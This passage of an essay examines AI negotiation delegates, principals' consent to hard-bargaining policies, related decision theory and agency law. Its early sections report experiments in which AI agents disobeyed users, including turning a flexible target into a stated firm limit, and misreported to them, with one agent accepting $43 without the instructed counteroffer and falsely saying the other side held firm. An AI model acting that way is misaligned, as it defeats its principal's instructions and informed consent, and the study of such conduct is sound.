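An involved user's agent generally bargained harder. Averaged over the games, it opened with more extreme offers and conceded in smaller steps, making 5.0 offers per negotiation compared with 2.9. This doesn't necessarily contradict the argument that a principal who reviews deals weakens her delegate, because that argument depends on the other side expecting her to give way. In PRESENT, each negotiation stood alone, so nobody could learn from earlier ones how she used her consent. The agents also couldn't end the talks themselves. Talks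 reached an impasse only when the turns ran out, so the experiment can't show how a user's involvement affects walkaways.

Users had not asked for some of the added firmness. Agents described a flexible preference as a fixed limit in 17.35% of runs with a user present and 2.92% of runs without one. One user told her agent that a figure was only a target and warned it against turning the figure into a firm limit, but the agent then told the other side that it was non-negotiable.

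Such claims had almost no correlation with payouts (0.08), as one would expect if the other side can't tell a real limit from a bluff. But they can still lose the principal a deal. If the bicycle seller had approved a flexible policy and the delegate announced a minimum of $200, a buyer who could pay only $150 might believe it and leave.

### What the user knows when she consents

PRESENT also casts doubt on how much consent protects the user. In the follow-up with four models, Pan and colleagues removed the final consent step but kept the rest of the user's involvement. The payout gain was 22.5%, compared with 24.0% when the user had to consent, a difference within the margin of error. The share of runs with misconduct towards the user fell from 13.4% to 4.3%. Pan and colleagues suggest that the request for consent is one of the main times an agent describes the deal to its user, and so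 one of the main times it can misdescribe it.

In one run, two agents were dividing $100 and the other side had asked for $43. The user told her agent to counter with $42 and to accept $43 only if the other side refused. The agent promised to do so but accepted $43 without making the counteroffer. It then reported that the other side had "held firm", and the user consented.

She knew what she was agreeing to because the software attached the recorded terms to every request for consent. In another run, the agent told its user that she would get two hats and a ball, but the attached terms listed only the hats, so she refused. However, the terms of a deal don't show whether a better one was available. The first user accepted $43 because she believed that $42 had failed, although nobody had offered $42.

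When Pan and colleagues gave the simulated user the full record of the talks between the agents, the rate of misconduct towards her was 13.9%, about the same as without the record. She couldn't have detected the misconduct from her payouts either, since false reports had almost no correlation with how much she earned. A real person might read the record more suspiciously, or might not open it at all.

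### Whether people hand over the decision

Real people may not want to give an agent that much freedom. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people play three rounds of the chip-trading game in groups of three, with a different kind of AI help in each round. An adviser recommended a move, which the player could change. A coach commented on a move the player had drafted. A delegate made the move itself, and the player could not veto it. All three used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had done better than human players in simulations.

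When asked which kind of help they would use again, 44% of participants chose the adviser, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach, while 21% wanted no help. Many who chose the adviser valued staying in control. Yet only access to the delegate seemed to raise the groups' combined gains. In an earlier experiment, groups of people without AI had captured 53.7% of the possible gains, and access to the delegate added 8.4 percentage points. The p-value was 0.033, or 0.10 after a correction for testing three kinds of help, so the evidence is suggestive at best. The adviser added 0.6 points and the coach 2.6, differences that could easily be due to chance.

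Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to what players did with the advice. Players asked the adviser for help with 55% of their offers and changed about 29% of its suggestions, more often shrinking the trade than enlarging it. Only 31% changed an offer after hearing from the coach, and they kept their first choice 96% of the time when deciding whether to accept someone else's offer. Time pressure may also have contributed, since the AI took more than ten seconds of each 60-second turn to respond.

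Involvement helped the users in PRESENT but seems to have hurt the groups here. The users in PRESENT were language models that knew their payoffs and pursued them, whereas these players were people who liked even swaps. The measures also differ, since PRESENT measures what one side earned, while the 8.4 points are the combined gain of all three players. The estimated gain for an individual player was smaller and not statistically significant, and in delegate games the players who never used the delegate for an offer earned slightly more than those who did. A principal who cares about her own share therefore has less reason to delegate than the group figure suggests.

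These players could turn the delegate on or off each turn, so they did not approve a standing policy either. They used the delegate for just under half of their offers and about a quarter of their replies.

### Choosing beforehand and choosing in the moment

Asking people to decide in advance can also change what they want. In *Social Decisions and Fairness Change When People's Interests Are Represented by Autonomous Agents*, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2018) compared people who programmed an agent to act for them with people who dealt with the other side directly. One task was the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and both get nothing if the other refuses. People who acted through an agent made fairer offers and were less likely to accept unfair ones. In a fuller negotiation, they were less likely to reach agreement with an unfair counterpart.

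De Melo, Marsella and Gratch found that people also became fairer when they only had to set out their decisions in advance, with no agent involved, so the machine itself may not be the cause. They argue that planning for every case leads people to take a broader view, consider the other side's position and rely on social norms. So a principal may sincerely instruct her delegate to refuse any offer below a fair share, but then wish it would accept when she sees a low offer that is still better than nothing.

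A seller's advance instructions may be no more stable than her reactions. In *Welcome to the Real World*, Mell, Lucas and Gratch (2018) had people negotiate for ten minutes with an automated agent that was either tough or fair, then asked what tactics they would want their own representative to use. Those who had faced a tough agent were more willing to endorse deception, even though the agent hadn't deceived them. A seller who writes her instructions just after a tough negotiation may therefore approve a harsher policy than she would have the week before. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) lists as an open question whether delegating to AI makes people more or less cooperative and honest over longer periods.

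## Whether it is rational to stand by a hard policy once it has failed

The delegate has set a firm price of $200 for the bicycle, but the buyer has offered $150 and shown that he can't pay more. The delegate phones the seller. She can accept the offer and gain $50, or she can follow the hard policy, have the delegate walk away, and gain nothing. No other buyer is waiting, and nobody else will hear how the talks ended. She still believes she was right to approve the policy, but does that give her a reason to carry it out?

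Philosophers have debated this question mostly with nuclear deterrence in mind. A country may be able to prevent an attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate. But if the attack came anyway, retaliating would kill millions of people and protect nobody. The bicycle sale has a similar structure, with far less at stake. The intention to walk away was worth having because it made buyers who could pay $200 do so, but walking away from this buyer achieves nothing. Philosophers in this debate assume that bluffing wouldn't have worked, since a seller who can fake an intention doesn't need to have it.

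### Gauthier's case for carrying it out

David Gauthier defended acting on such intentions in *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984). MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, reconstructs the argument, which runs as follows when applied to the seller:

1. An action is rational if it serves her aims better than the alternatives.
2. Forming the intention to walk away from anyone who refuses $200 serves her aims best, so it is rational to form it.
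3. Nobody can rationally intend to do something irrational.
4. Walking away from someone who refuses $200 is therefore rational.

Step 3 can also be used to argue against step 2. If walking away is irrational because it wastes $50, then the seller could not rationally have intended to do it. Gauthier answered by changing the standard for rational action. On his account, a rational person adopts the dispositions that serve her best, and an action is rational if it expresses one of them, even when a different action would serve her better at the time. She may reconsider if something happens that she did not foresee. But the seller knew that one buyer in three would refuse, so a refusal gives her no grounds to reconsider.

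Mark Vorobej replied, and MacIntosh agrees, that the best disposition changes too. Until the buyer answers, the seller's best disposition is to walk away, but once he has refused, it is to take $150. A seller who acts on whichever disposition serves her best should therefore take the money. Gauthier thought this counted the same risk twice, because she had already allowed for a refusal when she chose the policy. MacIntosh answers that she allowed for it when the policy could still succeed, which is no longer possible.

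### The toxin puzzle

Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, put the problem in a simpler form. A billionaire will pay you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will detect whether you have the intention. If you do, the money will be in your account by morning, and you will be free to change your mind about drinking. The contract forbids hypnosis and any side arrangement that would give you another reason to drink, such as signing away your fortune if you don't.

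A million dollars is well worth a day's illness, so you have an excellent reason to form the intention to drink. But you also know that when the afternoon comes, you will gain nothing by drinking. Kavka concludes that forming this intention is impossible or extremely difficult. He sees an intention as a disposition to act that rests on reasons for the act itself, and the million dollars is a reason to intend to drink but not a reason to drink. You can't intend something just because intending it would benefit you, and the same is true of belief.

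The seller faces the same difficulty before the talks begin. The hard policy is worth $16.67 more to her on average, which gives her a reason to intend to walk away, but she expects to have no reason to do so when the time comes. If Kavka is right, she may not be able to adopt the policy just by resolving to. Unlike the person in the puzzle, she can make side arrangements, such as using a delegate that has its own reasons to hold out or one that can't reach her in time, but the difficulty returns if the delegate can phone her.

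Kavka had discussed the moral version of the problem in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978). People normally judge an intention by the act it leads to. A deterrent intention also affects how other people behave, and if it works, the act never takes place. Kavka argued that when these effects on others are important enough, it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. He added that a person who is both rational and morally good can't form such an intention without first becoming worse in some way.

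### Lewis's two verdicts

Philosophers disagree about how to judge a good intention that leads to a bad act. Anthony Kenny condemned both the intention and the act, Gauthier accepted both, and David Lewis sided with Kavka in accepting the intention but condemning the act. In *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (1984), Lewis rejects Gauthier's charge that this is inconsistent. Forming an intention today and carrying it out tomorrow are different acts, so a person can approve of one and not the other. Lewis regrets only that forming the intention, which is right, may cause the wrong act. On this view, the seller was right to approve the hard policy and would be wrong to walk away now.

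Lewis considers the objection that forming a genuine intention may require giving yourself a desire to act on it, which acting on it would then satisfy. He replies that if the new desire conflicts with the rest of what you want, satisfying it is rational only in a minimal sense. MacIntosh goes further, arguing that it can be rational to change your preferences when different ones would better serve those you have now. A seller who came to care about holding her price for its own sake could then rationally walk away. Few people can change what they want so easily, but a principal can look for a delegate that already wants to hold out.

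Lewis also points out that many threats raise no puzzle, because carrying them out serves some further purpose. A dealer whose later customers will hear about any concession can justify refusing $150 without a theory of intentions, because accepting it would lose her money on later sales. The philosophical dispute matters only when carrying out the threat serves no further purpose.

### Why Gauthier changed his mind

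Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, still held that a commitment can make a costly action rational, but added a test. When the time comes to act, a person should compare how she will fare if she honours the commitment with how she would have fared if she had made none. She should honour it if doing so leaves her at least as well off. Otherwise, the commitment has proved foolish, and she should do whatever is now best for her.

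Sincere assurances often pass this test. Gauthier imagines two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart, and who both do better if they harvest together. The farmer whose crops ripen first is about to retire to Florida, so once his neighbour has helped him, he gains nothing by helping in return. But his neighbour helped only because the farmer sincerely promised to return the favour, and the farmer is better off exchanging help than he would have been harvesting alone, so he should keep his word. By the same test, Gauthier would drink the toxin, because he would rather have the million dollars and the illness than neither.

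Threats normally fail the test. People make a threat to prevent something, so they have to carry it out only when it hasn't worked. A one-off threat that fails has brought them no benefit, and carrying it out leaves them worse off than if they had never made it. In 1984, Gauthier had said they should carry it out if their original reasoning still seemed sound. He now thought that this ignored what they had since learned, that the threat had not been to their advantage. Similarly, the seller judged the odds correctly but now knows that she has met the one buyer in three with whom the hard policy loses money.

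The new test also rules out some worthwhile gambles. Suppose exchanging help will be worth 8 to the retiring farmer with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise, while harvesting alone is worth 5. An unconditional promise to help is then worth 6.4 on average, so he would like to make it. But if he is unlucky, keeping the promise will leave him with 0 instead of 5, so under the test he should break it. The only promise he can sincerely make is to help if he is lucky. In Gauthier's example, that isn't enough to persuade the neighbour, who averages 8 under such a promise and can get 9 alone.

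### One sale and ten

With a single bicycle, the seller should take the $150 under this test, because walking away leaves her with nothing, whereas the flexible policy would have gained her $50. Gauthier adds that a rational person who foresees this can't sincerely threaten to walk away. Unless something other than her own resolve holds the delegate to its price, she can't get the hard policy's extra $16.67.

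In a later paper, MacIntosh describes the 1994 theory as allowing only assurances, but Gauthier went on to defend threats that belong to a general policy. Gauthier's example is a firm that retaliates whenever a competitor cuts prices. In a given case, retaliation may cost the firm more than it gains, even counting the effect on its reputation. On his view, retaliating is still rational if, at that moment, the firm expects to be better off than if it had never adopted a policy of making threats, counting both the benefits the policy has already brought and those the firm can still expect.

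Suppose the seller adopts the hard policy for ten bicycles. At the start, she expects to gain $666.67, compared with the $500 she would have gained under the flexible policy. Each refusal then lowers her expected total by $66.67, and each sale at $200 raises it by $33.33.

| When a buyer refuses $200 | Expected total if she walks away | What Gauthier's test recommends |
|---|---|---|
| First sale | $600 | Walk away |
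| Second sale, after one refusal | $533 | Walk away |
| Third sale, after two refusals | $467 | Take $150 |
| Tenth sale, after six successes | $600 | Walk away |
| Tenth sale, after four successes | $400 | Take $150 |

The right response to a refusal can therefore depend on whether it is part of a policy and how that policy has done so far. The seller of one bicycle should relent at once, while the seller of ten should accept the first two refusals, even though each costs her $50.

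Gauthier excludes what he calls apocalyptic threats, which would bring disaster on the person who had to carry them out. Suppose a company would go bankrupt without a supply contract. However unlikely the supplier is to refuse, the company can't sincerely threaten to walk away over a small discount, because nothing it gained from such threats could make up for bankruptcy. The same reasoning seems to rule out a policy of walking away from every bicycle buyer who refuses, even if all ten do. The seller could instead stand firm only while she still expects at least $500 in total. But if buyers know this condition and can see her record, the third buyer has good reason to refuse after two refusals, even if he could pay $200. The expected totals in the table would then be too high.

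In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) objects to counting past benefits. He imagines being stranded on an island with someone who tries to enslave him with threats. Parfit makes himself ignore all threats, and this saves his life. Later, the other person threatens to blow them both up unless Parfit hands over a coconut. Parfit has still gained more from his disposition to ignore threats than he will lose from it, so by Gauthier's reasoning he should keep the coconut and die.

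The tenth sale after six successes is a milder example. The seller has already gained $600, and accepting $150 from the last buyer would raise her gain to $650. It is hard to see why money she can't lose should give her a reason to turn down another $50. Parfit considers a revised principle, on which it is rational to act on a disposition if having it benefits you at the time. That principle gives her no reason to refuse the tenth buyer, though it might support refusing the first if later buyers would hear of a concession or if she couldn't relent once and then be firm again.

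### Resolute choice

McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) asks more generally how people should carry out plans. A myopic chooser does whatever looks best at each step. A sophisticated chooser rejects any plan she predicts she won't carry out. A resolute chooser, whom McClennen defends, adopts the best plan and then makes her later choices fit it.

A sophisticated seller foresees that she would accept $150 after a refusal, so she either asks $150 from the start or pays for a way to bind herself. If she cares about her average gain, binding herself is worth up to $16.67. A resolute seller can get the same advantage without paying, provided that she will keep to her plan and buyers can tell that she will.

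McClennen himself raises the objection that people may be able to make resolutions but not carry them out, because when the time comes they will choose as if they were starting afresh. If so, the resolute plan was never available, and the sophisticated seller loses nothing by passing it up.

According to Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self*, McClennen's defence of resolute choice covers only plans that a person can defend both when she makes them and when she has to act on them. After one refusal in a series of ten, the seller might still defend the hard policy, because she expects it to earn her $600. If she had only one bicycle to sell, she would have to defend a plan that now offers her nothing.

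Bratman (1999), in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, rejects both resolution and sophistication. As Alberts explains in *Bratman on Intending*, Bratman finds resolution too restrictive because it prevents people from changing course when their preferences change. Sophistication, on the other hand, can't explain why people should sometimes keep to an intention despite what they now prefer. Bratman instead asks whether a person would regret abandoning the plan once the plan is over. Someone who gives in to temptation may regret it the next day, but someone who has the million dollars and doesn't drink the toxin won't. A seller who takes $150 for her only bicycle will probably be glad that evening. If she had nine more bicycles to sell, and their buyers learned from the first sale that she gives way, she might well regret it by the time she had sold the last one.

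### Updateless decision theory

The computer engineer Wei Dai judges choices from the earlier standpoint in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a 2009 post on the forum LessWrong that introduced what became known as updateless decision theory. Under most decision theories, an agent revises its probabilities after observing something and then chooses the best action. Dai's agent keeps its original probabilities. It evaluates each possible response to an observation by working out how well an agent disposed to respond that way would do on average across all the situations it originally considered possible.

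If buyers can predict whether the seller will relent, and lose nothing by waiting, she loses the hard policy's whole advantage by being willing to relent. She should therefore walk away, even from a single buyer who she knows can't pay more than $150. But if buyers can't predict what she will do, relenting loses her nothing with those who can pay $200 and gains her $50 from the others, so she should accept.

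Critics object that an updateless agent makes real sacrifices for the sake of possibilities it knows didn't happen. Vladimir Nesov's "counterfactual mugging", another LessWrong post from 2009, is the standard example. A reliable predictor tosses a coin, and it lands tails. The predictor asks you for $100 and explains that it would have given you $10,000 if the coin had landed heads, but only if you were someone who would pay on tails. An updateless agent pays, although it knows the coin landed tails.

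Defenders reply that such agents do better on average, and that anyone would choose in advance to be one. Gauthier made a similar argument for his own theory, and Parfit's answer to him applies here too. You may benefit from having a disposition, or even from believing that it is rational to act on it, even if acting on it is not rational.

For an isolated sale, Kavka's and Lewis's reasoning and Gauthier's 1994 test all favour taking the $150. Better average results are a good reason to become firm before the buyer answers, but a weaker reason to turn down $50 afterwards. A principal who wants the benefits of a hard policy in a single negotiation would therefore do better to make sure nobody can ask her to relent than to rely on her own resolve.

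### Carrying out, regretting and revising

Suppose the delegate couldn't reach the principal and walked away from the deal. When she hears about it that evening, it is too late to decide whether to carry out the policy, but she can still judge what happened.

The seller may regret the result, since she would rather have had the $50. She can also think the delegate acted rightly, even if she agrees with Lewis that she would have been wrong to walk away herself. The delegate had a reason to walk away that she lacked, because it had her instructions to follow. The seller chose the policy and the delegate carried it out, unlike in the toxin puzzle, where the person who forms the intention also has to drink the toxin.

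These judgments are compatible because they concern different things. The seller can approve of the policy and of the delegate's conduct, and still regret that the bicycle didn't sell. She doesn't need an overall verdict on the failed negotiation, just as Lewis saw no need for one on a man who has rightly formed an intention to retaliate and is now ready to do something terrible. Lewis described such a man as a mixture of good and evil.

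She may also revise the policy before the next sale. The hard policy does better on average than the flexible one only if more than half of buyers can pay $200, so she should lower her price if she comes to believe that fewer can. She might also lower it because her circumstances have changed, for example if she is moving abroad and has less use for an unsold bicycle. Neither change means she was wrong to approve the hard policy earlier. If neither her beliefs about buyers nor her needs have changed, regret alone is no reason to choose differently next time.

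The principal changes the policy if she lowers the price for the next buyer. She also changes it if she tells the delegate to phone her after every refusal, even if the delegate still opens with a firm $200. But lowering the price for the buyer who has just refused is a failure to carry out the current policy.

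## When a principal can fairly reject a failure of an approved policy

A seller may stand by the hard policy and the delegate that carried it out, but still want to say that she doesn't accept the failed sale. Whether that is fair depends on what she means and whom she says it to.

### Five ways to reject a result

She may only be voicing disappointment, which makes no claim on anyone.

She may also withdraw the policy for later sales without anyone's agreement. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of American law that courts often follow, a principal can end an agent's authority at any time by telling the agent, even if they had agreed otherwise. There are narrow exceptions, such as a power given as security. Buyers can know this, which makes it harder for her to commit to a negotiating position by using a delegate.

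Blaming the delegate is a stronger claim, because it implies the delegate did something wrong. The principal can demand compensation only if the wrong also cost her money or someone had promised to cover the loss. She can refuse to be bound only if there is a deal, and she has no contract with the buyer who left. If the delegate had instead sold the bicycle for $90, the principal would want to know whether she could get out of the sale.

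Her approval of the policy stands in her way only when she blames someone, asks for money or tries to escape a deal.

### The case for holding her to the policy

The seller knew that one buyer in three would refuse $200. She turned down the flexible policy because of what the other two buyers would pay. If she blames the delegate for losing the $150 buyer, the delegate can fairly answer that she agreed to that risk.

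Her loss resembles what the philosopher Ronald Dworkin called "option luck" in *What Is Equality?* (1981). Option luck is how a deliberate gamble turns out, when the person should have anticipated the risk and could have declined it. Brute luck is how a risk that nobody chose to run turns out, such as being hit by a falling meteorite. Dworkin argued that people who gamble and lose have no claim on those who win. Both had the same chances, and if winners had to share with losers, neither could have had the gamble they wanted.

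The comparison holds only if the seller could have declined. If every delegate she could afford bargained hard, and she had no way to sell the bicycle herself, a failed sale would be closer to brute luck.

If the seller could recover $50 from the delegate's provider after every failed sale, she would end up with what the flexible policy would have earned in those cases. She would then gain $100 two times in three and $50 otherwise, an average of $83.33. The extra $16.67 per negotiation would come from the provider, not from better bargaining. A right to keep the gains from a gamble and pass on the losses is a kind of option, which people normally have to buy, but she would get it free.

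The refund would also reward her for bargaining too hard. The hard policy beats the flexible policy's $50 only if more than half of buyers can pay $200, but with the refund it is better for her if even one buyer can pay.

| Share of buyers who can pay $200 | Average from hard bargaining alone | Seller's average with a $50 refund | Provider's average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two in three | $66.67 | $83.33 | $16.67 |
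| One in two | $50.00 | $75.00 | $25.00 |
| One in four | $25.00 | $62.50 | $37.50 |
| One in ten | $10.00 | $55.00 | $45.00 |

In the last row, the seller gains $5 by choosing the hard policy, but she and the provider together lose $40. With the original three buyers, the refund also removes her reason to prefer a firm price of $200 to one of $250, because she now averages $83.33 with either. The higher price still costs the provider twice as much.

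Such a refund is fair if she pays for it. At a premium of $16.67 per sale, she would end up with either $83.33 or $33.33, and the provider would break even on average. The square-root seller, who preferred the flexible policy for a single sale, would score this arrangement at 8.01, compared with 7.07 for the flexible policy. The provider would have to control the asking price, because otherwise she could buy the cover and then hold out for $250. Dworkin made the related point that someone who could have insured against a misfortune and chose not to has taken a gamble on that too.

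### Failures she did not agree to

These arguments protect a delegate only if it did what she approved, and if she knew what she was approving.

Suppose she told the delegate to ask a firm $200, and it asked a firm $230. A buyer who could pay exactly $200 left. She had accepted losing buyers who could pay only $150, but this one would have bought under her policy, so losing him cost her $100. She can fairly blame the delegate and ask for the money. If the buyer's maximum was $150, he would have left at either price. She can still blame the delegate for disobeying her, but not for the lost sale.

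If she had only told it to "negotiate hard", $230 might have been a reasonable reading of her instructions. Similarly, under the Restatement, an agent has actual authority if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated, that she wants it to act as it does, even if she privately meant something else. A principal who gives vague instructions can therefore call fewer failures departures from them.

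She also has a fair complaint if someone misstated the risk. Suppose the provider told her that one buyer in ten would refuse, when the true figure was one in three. At the false odds, the square-root seller would score the hard policy at 9 and choose it, but at the true odds she would have turned it down. She can fairly ask the provider to make up the loss, because she accepted a gamble she didn't want on the basis of a false figure. A seller who cares only about her average gain can also object to the false figure, but her case is weaker because she would have chosen the hard policy anyway.

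If the provider gave the principal its best estimate and explained how uncertain it was, she accepted that uncertainty along with the policy, even if the estimate proves wrong. But a correct figure doesn't help a principal who can't tell what it means. For example, "succeeds with 67% of buyers" could easily leave her thinking that the other 33% pay a little less.

The Restatement also offers a useful standard here, although it applies to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal, such as acting for an adverse party in a deal with the principal. The principal's consent excuses such conduct only if the agent acted in good faith and disclosed every material fact that it knew, or should have known, would reasonably affect her judgment. She can waive disclosure by making clear that she doesn't want to know. By the same reasoning, a seller who declined to read a clear explanation of the odds has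 less reason to complain than one who never received it.

Sometimes the delegate follows the principal's instructions in circumstances she hadn't approved them for. Suppose it can read her email and learns during the negotiation that she has accepted a job abroad and leaves tomorrow. An unsold bicycle is now worth only $20 to her, so turning down $150 costs her $130. She didn't consider that loss when she approved the policy, and the delegate had good reason to check with her. Under the Restatement, an agent's authority ends when circumstances should lead it to conclude that the principal would no longer consent. If the delegate couldn't read her email, however, she should have told it about the move.

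The arrival of a $150 buyer is not a change of circumstances in this sense, because she counted him when she approved the policy.

Finally, the delegate may have used means she never authorised. Suppose it tells the buyer that someone else has already offered $200, and he asks for proof, discovers the lie and leaves. She accepted the risk of losing him over the price, but not over a lie. "Hard bargaining" might cover some bluffing about whether a price is final, unless she ruled that out, but it doesn't cover inventing a rival buyer.

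To be consistent, she has to reject successful lies as well. If the invented offer persuades a buyer to pay $240, she can't keep the extra $40 and then blame the delegate the next time someone catches it lying, because that would give her another free option. Her approval also wouldn't make the lie acceptable to the buyer, who never agreed to it.

### Consent to a rare and very large loss

The phrase "hard bargaining" suggests failures like losing one bicycle sale in three, but it less clearly covers a disaster.

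Suppose a manufacturer lets its delegate bargain hard over parts. In 999 negotiations out of 1,000, this saves $1,000 compared with a flexible policy. In the other one, the delegate walks away from the only firm that makes a vital part, and the factory stands idle at a cost of $500,000. The hard policy is still better by an average of $499 per negotiation. A manager who watched 200 trial negotiations before approving it would have an 82% chance of never seeing this failure.

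One reason to hold the manager to the policy is that any manager knows hard bargaining can end in an expensive walkaway. Another is that the company has kept the savings from all the other negotiations. But she could have had nearly all of those savings without this loss. If the delegate can recognise a sole supplier, an instruction to be flexible with such firms would raise the policy's average advantage from $499 to $999. No manager who had thought of this case would have left that instruction out, so it is hard to read "bargain hard" as her consent to walking away from a sole supplier.

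Her position is weaker if nobody can identify sole suppliers in advance, because she then can't have the savings without the risk of disaster. Her approval covers the loss if the provider told her about the one-in-a-thousand chance and the $500,000, but not if it knew those figures and told her only that some talks would fail. If she knew that only one firm made the part and the delegate didn't, she should have told the delegate.

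Under the Restatement's rule on disloyal conduct, a principal can likewise consent in advance only to specified types of acts that she could reasonably expect in the ordinary course of the relationship. A stoppage that happens once in a thousand negotiations and costs 500 times the usual saving is hard to describe as ordinary.

### Prospects or results

Before the talks, a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $500,000 is an expected loss of $500. Afterwards, the company has lost either nothing or $500,000. Moral philosophers disagree about whether the expected loss or the actual loss should determine if a risk can be justified to the person who bears it.

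The dispute is sharpest among contractualists who follow T. M. Scanlon. Scanlon holds that an action is wrong if it would break any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Endörfer (2025) explains in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* that people may object to a principle only for personal reasons, and may not add up small benefits to many people to outweigh a grave harm to one. "Ex ante" contractualists look at each person's prospects beforehand and discount a possible harm by how unlikely it is. "Ex post" contractualists count a harm at its full size if someone can be expected to suffer it, even if nobody knows who that will be.

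In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), Johann Frick defended the ex ante view with an example that Rüger retells in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018). A virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. About a thousand children can be expected to die if all receive the second vaccine. Because death is worse than a paralysed leg, the ex post view favours the first.

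Frick considers one child at a time. In Rüger's illustrative numbers, full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, so the first vaccine is worth 8 to a child and the second 9.99. Anyone who cared only about that child would choose the second, and the same is true of every other child. Whoever chooses the second vaccine can therefore tell each child, including those who will die, that the choice was in that child's own best interest.

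A delegate can give its principal the same justification if the policy offered her the best prospects by her own standard. The delegate doesn't need to break a large decision into individual ones, because the same person, the seller, takes both the gains and the losses.

The main difficulty for the ex post view is that it seems to forbid too much. Endörfer discusses air travel, where debris occasionally falls from aircraft onto people who never fly. It will eventually injure someone severely, and that injury is worse for them than losing air travel would be for any passenger, so the ex post view appears to rule out flying. James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, warns that the ex post view would make the risks of most public policies hard to justify. A provider with thousands of users would face a similar problem, since some of them are almost certain to suffer a serious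 loss whatever policy it offers. Endörfer defends the view by replying that it applies only to foreseeable harms, and that compensation can make many risky activities acceptable.

Rüger objects that the ex ante view lets ignorance change what is right. Suppose a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes and makes you choose where he shoots. He will either kill Zeta, who is in the weakest box, or disfigure the other 25, which would lower the value of their lives from 10 to 9.5. Zeta has much more to lose than the others, so both ex ante and ex post contractualists would spare her. Now suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in the weakest one. Each hostage's prospects average 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weakest box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. Under the ex ante view, you should now let him kill whoever is in the weakest box, even though only what people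 know has changed.

The objection matters for a provider that chooses one policy for many users. Suppose a third of them live in towns where no buyer can pay more than $150. If the provider doesn't know which users these are, it can tell each of them that the hard policy gave her a two-in-three chance of gaining $100. That justification is poor if the provider could have identified them from their addresses. According to Rüger, Frick accepts that a policy can be justifiable when identifying the people it will harm would be very expensive. A provider that could identify them cheaply doesn't have this defence.

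Endörfer also argues that ex ante reasoning can't support a right to compensation. Rahul Kumar, an ex ante contractualist, would allow air travel only with proper safety standards and a right to compensation for anyone it injures. Suppose Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies, loses an arm to falling debris. Each of the ten million people who live under flight paths and get no benefit from them had a one-in-a-million chance of such an injury. Endörfer argues that since ex ante reasoning discounts Jeb's injury by the odds against it, it should discount his compensation too. If fair compensation for an arm were $1 million, he could claim only $1. James suggests that an ex ante contractualist should ask what efforts to compensate people could reasonably be expected, given the evidence available when a court decides.

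Rüger notes that Scanlon first took the ex post view but has since changed position and credited an earlier version of Frick's article. James recommends the ex ante view, adding that its supporters must firmly deny "moral luck", the idea that how a decision turns out can affect how wrong it was. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* takes a third position, which is to discount harms by objective risk instead of by what people know. That could matter for the seller. If the $150 buyer had already called when she approved the policy, his maximum was a settled fact, and her one-in-three odds reflected only her ignorance. Frick doesn't think this distinction matters morally.

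The ex ante view is more convincing between a principal and her own delegate. The seller stood to gain from the risk she ran, and she could have declined it. Endörfer's argument is about people like Jeb, who had no such choice and nothing to gain, so it does not give her a claim to compensation for an ordinary failed sale. The argument may help people harmed by a policy that someone else approved. If the manufacturer's factory stands idle, for example, the workers who lose wages can object that the savings never went to them.

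### Legal rules for authorised and unauthorised deals

The law treats a principal's complaint against her delegate separately from her obligations to the other side. American agency law covers only delegates that are persons, so a machine or computer program can't be an agent, even when it acts as an intermediary (Kleinberger, 2011). Its rules therefore apply directly to a human delegate and only by analogy to an AI.

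A deal that a human delegate makes with actual authority binds the principal without further approval. This agrees with the moral argument, because she can't accept the benefits of the delegate's authority and then disown a deal that falls within it. But she may also have to honour a deal that breaks her instructions. Suppose she tells the buyer that the delegate is handling the sale, and privately tells the delegate to take no less than $200. The delegate sells for $150. If the buyer reasonably relied on what she told him, the delegate had what lawyers call apparent authority and the sale stands. Her complaint is fair, but she has to take it to the delegate, because the buyer did nothing wrong.

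If the delegate had no authority of either kind, she can still adopt the deal afterwards by ratifying it. The Restatement, as quoted in an American Law Institute report on a federal appeals case, defines ratification as affirming an earlier act so that it takes effect as if the agent had been authorised. The Ninth Circuit, which decided the case, treated the Restatement as the federal common law of agency. Its jury instruction *4.7 Ratification* requires a conscious decision to approve, made with full knowledge of all relevant events. That matches the moral requirement that consent be informed. The user in Pan and colleagues' study who consented to $43 based on a false report would have a good argument that her approval did not meet this standard.

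A principal can't ratify only the parts of a deal she likes. If the delegate sells the bicycle for $200 but, without authority, promises the buyer a year of free repairs, the principal can't keep the $200 and refuse the repairs. Under the Restatement, ratifying only part of a transaction has no effect. California's Civil Code instead treats ratification of part of an indivisible transaction as ratification of the whole.

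This is the free-option argument applied only to a single deal. If the delegate made ten separate sales without authority, the principal could ratify the seven she liked and reject the other three. If she authorises a policy in advance, she loses that choice and all ten sales bind her. Ratification can't reverse a walkaway, because there is no contract to adopt and the buyer has gone.

The legal protection for company directors comes closer to judging a policy by its prospects. Under the business judgment rule, American courts presume that directors made a decision on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that it served the company. The Delaware Supreme Court described the rule in roughly those terms in *Aronson v. Lewis* (1984). If nobody rebuts the presumption, the directors aren't liable just because the decision turned out badly. A board that approves a tough position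 in merger talks can therefore lose the merger without owing anything to the shareholders, who can still vote for different directors.

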